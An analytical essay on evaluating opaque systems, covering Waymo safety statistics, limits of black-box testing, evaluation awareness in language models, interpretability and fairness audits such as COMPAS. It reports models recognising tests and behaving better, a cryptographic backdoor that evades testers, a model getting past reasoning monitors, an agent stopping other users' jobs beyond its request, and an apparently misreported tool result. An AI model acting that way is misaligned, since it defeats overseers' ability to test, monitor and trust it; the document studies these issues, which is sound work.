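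Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating reviews and proofs as evidence that a program has no faults at all. Suppose reviewers are 99% sure that a program is faultless, and the remaining 1% is the chance that it has a fault that causes a failure every 10,000 hours on average. Running the program for 30,000 hours without a failure cuts that chance to 0.05%. If the fault would cause a failure only once in a million hours, the same test leaves the chance at 0.97%. Testing can therefore largely rule out faults that cause frequent failures, but confidence about rarer ones has to come from other evidence.

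People have much less evidence for judging a neural network. Its code is a short routine of multiplications and additions, so a few tests could exercise every decision in the code whatever the weights were. No reviewer can trace "stop for pedestrians" to particular weights. The developer's record with earlier products is only weak evidence. On Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n* will succeed again with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. Opacity therefore makes it harder to rule out extremely rare failures before release. For less rare failures, people can sometimes collect enough evidence on the road.

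### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless taxis have driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), the company's September figures cover 271 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer causing any injury. It also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

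Waymo compares its cars with people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It takes the human crash rates from police records and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because the police never hear about an estimated 32% of them. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human drivers include drunk and tired ones, so Waymo might have a smaller advantage over a sober, attentive person.

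Waymo's previous release, which covers 220.6 million miles to March 2026, is detailed enough to show where the evidence is limited. The table uses its figures for crashes that caused serious injury or death. The last column gives the chance of seeing so few of these crashes if Waymo's cars had them as often as human drivers do.

| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Chance of so few |
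|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 67.1 | 29 | 2 | under 0.1% |
| Phoenix | 80.6 | 10 | 1 | under 0.1% |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 8 | 0 | under 0.1% |
| Austin | 15.8 | 2.7 | 0 | about 7% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 1.2 | 0 | about 30% |

A clean record is therefore weak evidence in Atlanta but strong evidence in Los Angeles. Across all five cities, there were about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. Counts this low vary a lot by chance, but even allowing for that, the true reduction in serious crashes is probably between 82% and 99%.

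Some kinds of crash are also too rare for a reliable comparison with human drivers. Waymo's cars were involved in 11 crashes at intersections in which an airbag went off, compared with 206 expected of human drivers. For head-on crashes the numbers were 8 and 11, and for secondary crashes, which follow an earlier collision, they were 17 and 25. Neither of the last two differences is statistically significant.

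Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even zero deaths over that distance would not quite show with 95% confidence that Waymo's cars do no worse. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor standard for city taxis. People can reasonably infer from the fall in serious injuries that these cars kill fewer people, but Waymo's figures don't measure that directly.

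Part of the fall in injuries may come from empty cars rather than better driving. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. A crash can't injure anyone inside an empty car, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. Empty cars cannot explain the 93% fall in crashes that injure pedestrians, or much of the fall in crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle.

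Outsiders have checked some of this. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety looked at about 50 million driverless miles and counted only the 64 crashes serious enough for a police report. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Austin was an exception, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

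Waymo's record over 271 million miles is good evidence that its cars have seriously hurt fewer people than human drivers would have on the same streets, and nobody had to understand the networks to collect it. It is weaker evidence about next year's cars, because the software changed over the several years in which those miles were driven. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. They think the only way to be confident that it has not is to run the changed program for a long time.

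### Releasing a system in stages

Waymo could gather most of this evidence only by putting cars on public roads. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had already argued that people might be unable to gauge safety accurately until a great many driverless cars were in use. The usual compromise is to start with a few cars in a small area, perhaps with a person ready to take over, and expand only if the record stays good.

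Suppose a company's cars drive a million miles without a serious crash. The company can then be 95% confident that they have fewer than 3 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have only 0.23, so the cars could still be 13 times as dangerous. To show with the same confidence that the cars are no worse than human drivers, the company needs about 13 million miles without a serious crash. If the cars were twice as dangerous as human drivers, they would have about six serious crashes over that distance instead of three. The company would probably notice and stop, but by then about three extra crashes would have happened.

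Passengers accept this risk when they book a ride, but pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers do not choose it, and they bear all of the risk of injury when a taxi is driving empty. People in cities that get the cars later benefit from evidence gathered by exposing people in the first cities to risk. If the cars are safer than human drivers from the start, as Waymo's may have been, the first cities benefit too, but nobody can be sure of that in advance. Littlewood and Strigini accept that regulators might set looser requirements early in a system's life, but want them to present this openly as a decision about how much risk is acceptable, instead of claiming that the technical evidence shows more than it does.

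Staged release does not suit systems such as nuclear shutdown equipment, where even one failure is unacceptable. It can also make a system seem safer than it is if the early stages leave out conditions that come later. Waymo's figures come from cities with no significant snow, so 271 million miles provide little evidence about how its cars would handle a blizzard.

### When a failure is rarer in tests than in use

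In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) uses snow as an example and calculates how far such a mismatch can mislead testers. The model behaves exactly like a safe one unless a certain condition, the trigger, is present. The trigger is present in at most a fraction ε of test cases but at least a fraction δ of cases in use. Harm is measured from 0 to 1 and averages ℓ₀ in ordinary cases and ℓ₁ when the trigger is present, so the trigger changes average harm by *L* = |ℓ₁ − ℓ₀|.

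Testers draw *m* cases at random from the test data and estimate how much harm the model will do on average in use. Srivastava proves that, whatever method they use, their expected error for either the safe model or the unsafe one will be at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The two models differ by at least δ*L* in the average harm they do in use. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, none of the test cases contains the trigger, so the models give identical results and the testers have to make the same estimate for both. Even an estimate halfway between the true values would be wrong by half the gap for each model. Srivastava's proof is slightly conservative and guarantees an error of at least a quarter of the gap, which is where the 4 comes from.

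For example, a car might drive perfectly except in snow, where it always crashes, so that *L* = 1. Suppose snow appears in one in a million test cases but in half of all cases in use. If the testers run 100,000 cases, the bound is 0.125 × 0.999999^100,000, or about 0.11, which is a large error when the true answer is either 0 or 0.5. With 3 million tests, the bound falls to 0.006 because the testers would probably have come across snow.

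They could also test the car in snow. The bound applies to people who sample at random from a fixed set of conditions, whereas black-box access lets them choose their own inputs. For testers who choose, Srivastava gives a separate lower bound on the error of (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε), which is about 0.0000002 with the same numbers. This second bound is so small because Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, which stops testers from guessing where it is but also makes it as rare in use as it is in testing. The figure of 0.11 is therefore a warning about unrepresentative tests, much like the one about shortcuts.

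Srivastava obtains a large gap even against testers who choose their inputs, but only by using cryptography. Each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves only when applying a function hidden inside the model to the second part gives the first. The function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Someone with the key can make every input during deployment a trigger, while testers without it have almost no chance of finding one. The result depends on such functions existing, which nobody has proved. It also requires that testers cannot compute the function themselves. If they could, they could create a trigger by choosing any second part and computing the matching first part.

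If these assumptions hold, a saboteur could build a model whose danger no feasible black-box test would reveal. Srivastava says the bounds do not imply that ordinary trained models behave like this. Looking inside the model might help against the saboteur, because the function must be somewhere in it. Testers who could find and run the function could make triggers, but they would have to understand at least that part of the model.

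Srivastava also argues that white-box access gets round the limits on testing. Here the testers have a probe, a program that reads the model's internal values and reports whether the trigger is active. Let γ be the share of triggers the probe catches plus the share of ordinary cases it correctly clears, minus 1. To estimate average harm to within *r*, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, it is enough to have

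18/(γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

cases from use and the same number from the test data. For a good probe (γ = 0.8), a margin of 0.05 and η = 0.05, that is about 62,000 of each.

The comparison with black-box testing is unequal, because only the white-box testers may sample cases from actual use. Anyone who had those cases could ignore the probe, run the model on them and average the harm. By the same inequality that Srivastava's proof relies on, about 740 cases would give the same accuracy. In the snow example, five cases from use would have a 97% chance of including snow. So the theorem shows the value of data from use much more than the value of seeing inside the model. It also assumes a probe that detects the trigger with known accuracy, and building one would require understanding a good deal about the model.

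Srivastava lists interpretability as one of several safeguards, along with constraints on a model's design, guarantees from training, and monitoring after release. Monitoring would soon expose the car that crashes in snow, but only after a crash. Testers have a harder problem if a model fails only when it isn't being tested, because a model that can detect tests could keep ε near zero and δ near one whatever inputs the testers chose.

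## Testing systems that can tell they are being tested

A car that crashes in snow would also crash on a snowy test track. The language models behind chatbots are harder to test, because recent ones can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, it could pass thousands of tests without showing people how it will behave in ordinary use. Some people who would judge a drug or a car by its results therefore think that judging these models requires looking inside them.

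### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that many of the risks of AI come from people's ignorance of how it works. Training could unintentionally produce a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Because the models are opaque, developers cannot predict such behaviour well and struggle to rule it out.

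Developers can look for faults in a model by interacting with it, and Amodei says that Anthropic does. But he thinks a model's outward behaviour is unreliable evidence of whether it is deceitful, because a deceitful model would try to seem honest. He compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer might be worth something, but nobody would rely on it. He hopes interpretability will become a kind of brain scan that developers could use to diagnose a tendency to lie, and then to check whether further training had corrected it.

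Amodei adds that opacity makes it hard to show that the danger is real. When he wrote, researchers had no solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in real-world conditions, and they could not detect a model's internal reasoning about doing so. The case for the danger therefore rested on theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable.

The comparison with a terrorist suits interviews better than behavioural tests in general. Police watch what a suspect does when nobody seems to be looking, or send an undercover officer to offer the suspect explosives. Testers can do much the same by giving a model an apparent chance to cheat. Amodei's argument therefore depends heavily on whether models can recognise such tests.

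### Nanda's reply

Neel Nanda, who also works on interpretability, used to believe it was the only realistic way to make safeguards for powerful AI highly reliable. He now thinks that view holds behavioural tests to a standard interpretability cannot meet either. A researcher who searches a model for signs of deception and finds none may have missed them. It is unclear whether the researcher would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be confident there were none. The available tools make errors, and a model's activity is hard to interpret when single neurons respond to several things. These problems would remain even if models never tried to hide anything.

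Researchers often study a simpler stand-in for a model, which they train to reproduce its internal activity in a more readable form. Barez and colleagues point out that the original may contain deception even if they find no sign of it in the stand-in, since two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways.

Some invented figures show how much each kind of evidence could contribute. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive. If a deceptive model would recognise every test and behave well in it, it would pass as reliably as an honest one, so the chance would stay at 10% however many tests it passed. Now suppose that an internal search would find the deception 70% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

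0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3%

This is useful evidence, but a 3% chance of deception is still far too high for a system that could do great harm. If the search would find only 7% of deceptive models, the chance barely falls, to 9.4%. Nobody knows yet which figure is closer to the truth.

Behavioural tests are more informative if the model sometimes fails to recognise them. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being deceptive before testing. If it is deceptive, it recognises each test with a probability of 80% and misbehaves whenever it doesn't; if it is honest, it always passes. A deceptive model has only about a 1% chance of passing 20 tests (0.8²⁰), so a model that passes them all has about a 0.1% chance of being deceptive. This assumes that recognising one test makes the model no more likely to recognise the next. If the 20 tests are variations on three scenarios, and a deceptive model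 recognises either every version of a scenario or none, it has a 51% chance of passing them all (0.8³). Passing then lowers the chance that the model is deceptive only to about 5%.

In 2025, Anthropic did not publish full results from tests that gave its model Claude Haiku 4.5 opportunities to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. Its explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), was that the model often wrote that it was in a test. Because all the tests were similar versions of three scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model had identified the remaining tests too, and did not trust the results to represent how it would behave in a real situation.

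Nanda doubts that either behavioural tests or internal checks will give highly reliable safeguards against AI far more intelligent than people. He recommends combining methods that fail in different ways. If a behavioural test catches 80% of deceptive models and an internal check catches 60%, together they catch 92% if their failures are independent, but only 80% if the internal check catches nothing that the test misses. So an unreliable internal check can still be worth having if it catches some deceptive models that behavioural tests miss.

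Some evidence suggests that internal checks can do this. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers deliberately gave language models harmful behaviour that standard safety training failed to remove. Other researchers could later detect from the models' internal activity when the behaviour was about to occur. This supports Amodei's view, although the researchers who detected the behaviour knew what they were looking for.

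### What developers have found

AI companies usually publish a report on their tests, called a system card, when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a statement from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo received early versions of the model in late January 2026, shortly before its release. It saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model's output often included statements that it was being tested. These were so frequent that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take a long time to develop. It gave no formal assessment and said that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model.

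The UK government's AI Security Institute spent three working days checking whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage. It also measured how often Opus 4.6 and two earlier models mentioned being in a test, and how well they could identify tests when asked.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions in which the model mentioned a test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
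| Correct when asked which of two conversations was a test | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Tests correctly identified when shown one conversation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at recognising tests, but counting only mentions would have made it look the least aware. Guessing would be right half the time on the paired conversations, so 80% is better than chance but far from perfect. The 45.5% is harder to interpret without knowing how many real conversations the model wrongly called tests. The Institute warned that the model might behave differently in its simulations than in real use, or might sabotage research so rarely that three days of testing would not reveal it.

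Newer models can also tell when they are being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests much more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity seems largely to separate tests from real use. So far the company has seen only modest effects on behaviour.

OpenAI studies a broader tendency that it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how people will grade or oversee it. In one test, OpenAI gave a model called GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking problems with a forbidden shortcut planted nearby. Astra never took the shortcut, while another OpenAI model, Sol, took it most of the time. A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that Astra reasoned about grading in at least half of its attempts and probably recognised the test. Sol's result shows that a model might take the shortcut, but the comparison does not show whether Astra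 was better behaved or just better at recognising a trap. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests, according to passages from OpenAI's system card that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests it was also better at getting past monitors that read its written reasoning.

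Tests remain useful despite evaluation awareness, because knowing that a model recognised a test gives people much less reason to discount its bad behaviour than its good behaviour. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain how its models behave.

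### Awareness that the model does not mention

Researchers look for awareness of being tested that a model never puts into words by examining its activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it processes text. They can train a second language model, called an activation verbaliser, to describe these numbers in English. In one design, a partner model reconstructs the numbers from the description alone, and training rewards both the verbaliser and its partner when the reconstruction is close. This encourages descriptions that carry information about the activations, but it does not guarantee that every statement in them is true.

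Anthropic used a verbaliser, which describes a model's activations in words, on Claude Mythos Preview just before each reply. In one test, the model played a shopping assistant on an illegal market, and a simulated user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and discussed nuclear proliferation as if the request were real. The verbaliser's description included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

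Anthropic's summary says that Mythos Preview showed unspoken awareness of a possible test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The figure depends heavily on what counts as a transcript. Each investigation can contain several separate conversations with the model, and the 29% apparently refers to these conversations, since 71.3% of them showed no unspoken awareness. Only 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness, whether spoken or unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. More than half of the full investigations showed some awareness, though this may be partly because some ended with an open discussion of the test.

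For comparison, Anthropic ran the verbaliser on about 2,700 turns from its staff's use of the model for coding. Seven turns, or 0.3%, showed awareness of a test. The signal was about 25 times as common in tests, which is good evidence that it tracks something about tests, but that may be how dramatic the situation is. The signal also appeared when a simulated bank customer hinted at suicide, and a real customer in the same state might produce it too. Anthropic acknowledges that false signals could be more common in high-stakes use than in coding.

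Anthropic built a simpler detector as a check, using the average difference between the model's activations on prompts that described a test and on prompts that described the same situation without mentioning a test. This detector was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so at least one of them must often be wrong. Anthropic was more confident about cases that both flagged.

Even an accurate measure of a model's awareness of being tested would not show whether that awareness changes its behavior. Mythos Preview did not behave noticeably better in the scenarios that prompted the most unspoken awareness than in others. But the scenarios also differed in many other ways, and a better comparison would change only the awareness.

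### Turning the signal down

Researchers can attempt this by weakening the signal inside the model and repeating the test. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic recorded the model's activations on pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair described an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, for example, and the other described an AI having a conversation with a user. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction, *v*, that stands for "this is a test". During the tests that followed, the researchers changed the model's activations, *h*, to

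*h*′ = *h* − α*v*

where α sets how strongly they suppress the signal. Anthropic kept the change to about a tenth of the usual size of the activations, because stronger changes made the model's answers strange. It also tried directions with no relevant meaning, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, in case any disturbance at all would change the model's behaviour.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite experiment, in which strengthening the signal made models from the Qwen3 and Olmo3 families more likely to say they were in a test. The size of the effect varied from model to model. This suggests the signal helps cause such remarks. With some strong changes, one model returned empty answers.

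Anthropic tried four versions of the signal on Opus 4.6. Suppressing one made the model moderately more likely to help people misuse it and to follow harmful instructions from the business deploying it. Deception and power-seeking increased less. Suppressing the other three, or the meaningless directions, had much smaller effects. In tests of blackmail, framing someone for a crime and sabotaging research, misbehaviour stayed near zero throughout. Suppression did not change the model's scores on biology questions, so there was no sign that it had been underperforming on purpose.

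An early version of Mythos Preview gave similar results. It cooperated more with misuse when Anthropic suppressed the signal, but it still misbehaved less often overall than Opus 4.6 did with the signal intact.

Apollo and OpenAI found a larger effect in an experiment on OpenAI's o3, where they edited the model's written reasoning instead of its activations. Removing remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, adding such remarks reduced it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Judging by the first result, a test that o3 recognised could understate its rate of covert actions by almost half.

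Anthropic cautions that a model's behaviour with the signal suppressed may not be its real behaviour. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in the real world than ordinary tests suggest. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would also protect people in real use. Similarly, a bank clerk might refuse an odd request because it looks like a check by head office. If someone removed that suspicion, the clerk would approve more fraudulent payments than in normal work, where the suspicion stops real fraud too.

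Suppression is also incomplete. In the blackmail test, suppression almost eliminated Opus 4.6's remarks about being tested, but a tool similar to the verbaliser still detected a fairly high rate of unspoken awareness. The absence of blackmail is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because the model may still have recognised the test.

### Searching for a planted fault

Researchers can compare methods more directly by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it had learned the automated graders used in training would score highly, even when those scores did not match what people want. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about this objective. Three could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective.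 The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find it.

This result does not show how much looking inside the model contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data and teams also used behavioural methods. Only one team was limited to black-box access, so a difference in skill or luck could also explain its failure. The result is often cited as a success for interpretability, and Amodei says that some teams used interpretability tools productively.

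In a broader comparison, *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 models and trained the models not to reveal it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools. Some of the internal tools helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other language models to generate a wide variety of questions. Several tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent much, which suggests that part of the problem is using internal evidence well after obtaining it.

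These results support Nanda's view that people underrate behavioural methods, but they may not fully apply to commercial models. Companies work hard to make those models seem friendly and honest, so the models' answers may reveal less than an experimental model's. Planted faults may also differ internally from faults that arise by accident in ordinary training, which could make the internal tools look better or worse than they are.

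Experience with Mythos Preview suggests that both approaches can miss faults that show up in real work. Before letting staff use the model as an agent in internal tools, Anthropic tested it for 24 hours and found no evidence of coherent harmful goals. The tests included conversations with the test signal suppressed. Staff later saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single job on a server, and it stopped similar jobs belonging to everyone else. Anthropic says monitored use revealed the most worrying behaviour, partly because its automated tests could not imitate very long working sessions.

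Internal evidence was more useful for explaining behaviour that people had already noticed. In one test of Opus 4.6, a faulty tool returned 492 as the answer to a problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. This looked like a lie, and internal features associated with deception were present. But when Anthropic traced the computation, it found that the model had already worked out the right answer while reading the problem, and this answer had competed with the tool's. The output would be the same whether the model had mixed up the two numbers or was trying to mislead, but these problems need different fixes.

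### What outside evaluators need to see

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators must now assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box test result. Apollo wants outside evaluators to receive the model's full written reasoning, its activations, permission to retrain it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company suppresses the signal that a model is being tested in its own tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Apollo thinks outside evaluators should have the same kinds of access as the company's own testers unless the company can show that they don't need it. Otherwise, it warns, governments and independent evaluators may soon struggle to check claims that a model will stay under human control.

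Apollo's assumption is stronger than the evidence. In its experiments, Anthropic found modest effects on some behaviours and none on others, but nobody could have learned this from black-box tests alone. If a company says that its model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, outsiders need something like the suppression experiment to check. This is a good argument for giving them the same access as the company, even if the company is right.

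Some of what Apollo asks for involves little understanding of the model's internals. The researchers needed more than ordinary access to edit o3's written reasoning, but they did not have to interpret its activations, and Nanda counts this sort of editing as a black-box method. Suppressing the test signal does require finding one direction in the activations, but researchers can do that without knowing how the model reaches its decisions. The experiments therefore support the case for white-box access more strongly than the necessity claim.

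The International AI Safety Report 2026 also warns that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Its authors think people still poorly understand how these models work inside, which gives little reason to expect that examining a model's internals can already reveal what the tests miss.

Barez and colleagues think internal analysis is most necessary for identifying intentions that a model's outputs conceal, confirming that the model lacks a capability, or guaranteeing its safety beyond tested conditions. They think it will probably remain indispensable in the near term, though better training might eventually make hidden faults rare enough that people could manage without it. But they also find current methods weakest at confirming that something is absent, as the problem with stand-ins shows, so their survey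 supports developing these methods more than it supports relying on them now.

In 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The company now routinely uses interpretability tools when it tests new models, and they have revealed awareness of being tested that the models did not mention. With 2027 weeks away, there is no good evidence that the tools detect most problems. Anthropic's two detectors of evaluation awareness often gave conflicting results for Mythos Preview. In one training exercise, the verbaliser's output suggested that the model was thinking about how it would be graded, but another tool, which breaks activity down into separate concepts, did not show this. Anthropic suspects that the second tool had not learned the relevant concept.

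In November 2026 Barez and colleagues judged that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained, are hard to apply to the largest models, and lack standard measures of success. Without such measures, it is hard to say what share of a model's problems any tool would find. In the same essay, Amodei also made a longer-term forecast that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, that is, between 2030 and 2035.

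## Judging fairness from decisions alone

People can have a complete record of a system's decisions and still disagree about whether they were fair. They may have different standards of fairness, or they may suspect that the system used improper grounds. An *outcome audit* checks for unfairness by comparing a system's decisions and errors across groups, or across matched cases that differ only in a detail such as a name. Auditors can do this without knowing how the system works, but they may miss some kinds of discrimination.

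### What auditors can compare

Suppose a court uses a tool that flags some defendants as likely to reoffend. Auditors could compare its *selection rates*, meaning the share of each group it flags. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) thinks that equal selection rates suit hiring and university admissions but are hard to justify for predicting crime.

Auditors could also compare *error rates*. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. A defendant who will not reoffend has most reason to care about the false positive rate.

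Or they could ask whether a flag means the same thing for each group. It does if the same share of flagged people in each group go on to reoffend, a share called the positive predictive value (PPV). Judges have reason to want the PPV to be equal across groups, because otherwise they would have to interpret the same flag differently depending on the defendant's race.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, did not disclose how it calculated the scores, so the journalists compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with records of who reoffended within two years.

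Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) found in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that the forecasts were right about as often for Black defendants (63%) as for white defendants (59%), but that the mistakes differed between the two groups. According to Chouldechova's summary, Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk, while those who did reoffend were about half as likely as white reoffenders to be rated low-risk.

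In *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the conclusion that its ratings were racially biased. It argued that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for Black and white defendants, because similar shares of each group's high-risk defendants went on to reoffend. Chouldechova checked this on 6,150 defendants and found it roughly true.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found that a data-processing mistake by ProPublica had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affected the positive predictive value (PPV) but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

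Both sides could be right, as simple counting shows. Suppose a share *p* of a group reoffends and the tool misses a share FNR of them. It then correctly flags *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Dividing the people it flags wrongly by the share of the group that does not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

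If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but reoffend at different rates, their false positive rates have to differ. The table shows an example with 1,000 people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend (PPV) | 80% | 80% |
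| Share of reoffenders missed (FNR) | 20% | 20% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged (FPR) | 20% | 5% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The court could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping the PPV at 80%, but the tool would flag only 100 of the group's 500 reoffenders. Or the court could accept a tool with error rates of 20% in both groups, which would flag 320 people in group B, only half of whom would reoffend.

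In Chouldechova's data, which predate Barenstein's correction, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the error rates had to differ somewhat if a high-risk rating was to mean the same thing for both groups. Criminal records explained only part of the difference. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

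Understanding the model does not remove this conflict. It would also arise with a points system anyone could read, or with a judge who flagged defendants by hand. People have to decide which kind of equality matters more, and that depends partly on what the court does with the flags. A false positive is much worse for the defendant if it leads to a longer sentence than if it leads to an offer of help.

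Outsiders can be wrong about how a tool works and still measure its errors correctly. Northpointe complained in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that other researchers had described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when most of these do not affect the risk score. Anyone can calculate the false positive rates without knowing how many inputs affect the score, because these rates depend only on the scores and on what the defendants did.

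### A health program that predicted costs

American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software scored patients from their insurance claims, without using race, and the hospital automatically put forward anyone scoring in the top 3%.

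The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients with their medical records. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure than white patients with the same score. If the software had ranked equally sick patients equally, the share of Black patients among those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

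The software looked fair when patients were compared by medical costs instead. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, averaging $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients at the median score. An auditor who had only the cost data would have concluded that a score meant the same thing for both groups.

The researchers could explain the difference because they knew the developers had trained the software to predict cost. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Software that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how sick Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues say that outsiders can document disparities like this one, but can only guess at the cause unless they know the training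 data, the objective and the method.

Knowing what the model predicted also helped the researchers find a remedy. They trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the models predicted total cost, compared with 26.7% when they predicted chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own records of about 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

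Knowledge of the model was valuable, but it was limited to one design choice, which a developer could disclose in a sentence. The audit depended more on having a measure of need that did not come from the bills.

### Changing only the name

When two groups get different results, a lender or employer can reply that the groups differ in ways that justify the gap. A matched-case audit avoids this argument by presenting the same case twice with one detail changed. Economists have long done this by sending employers fictitious job applications. In a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, applications with distinctively white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

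Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 language models whether to call back applicants for real entry-level jobs, using 24,024 pairs of profiles for each model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443. The gap is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

in favour of white names. If race made no difference, those 1,396 pairs should have split about evenly, and chance would almost never produce a split this uneven. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3 points.

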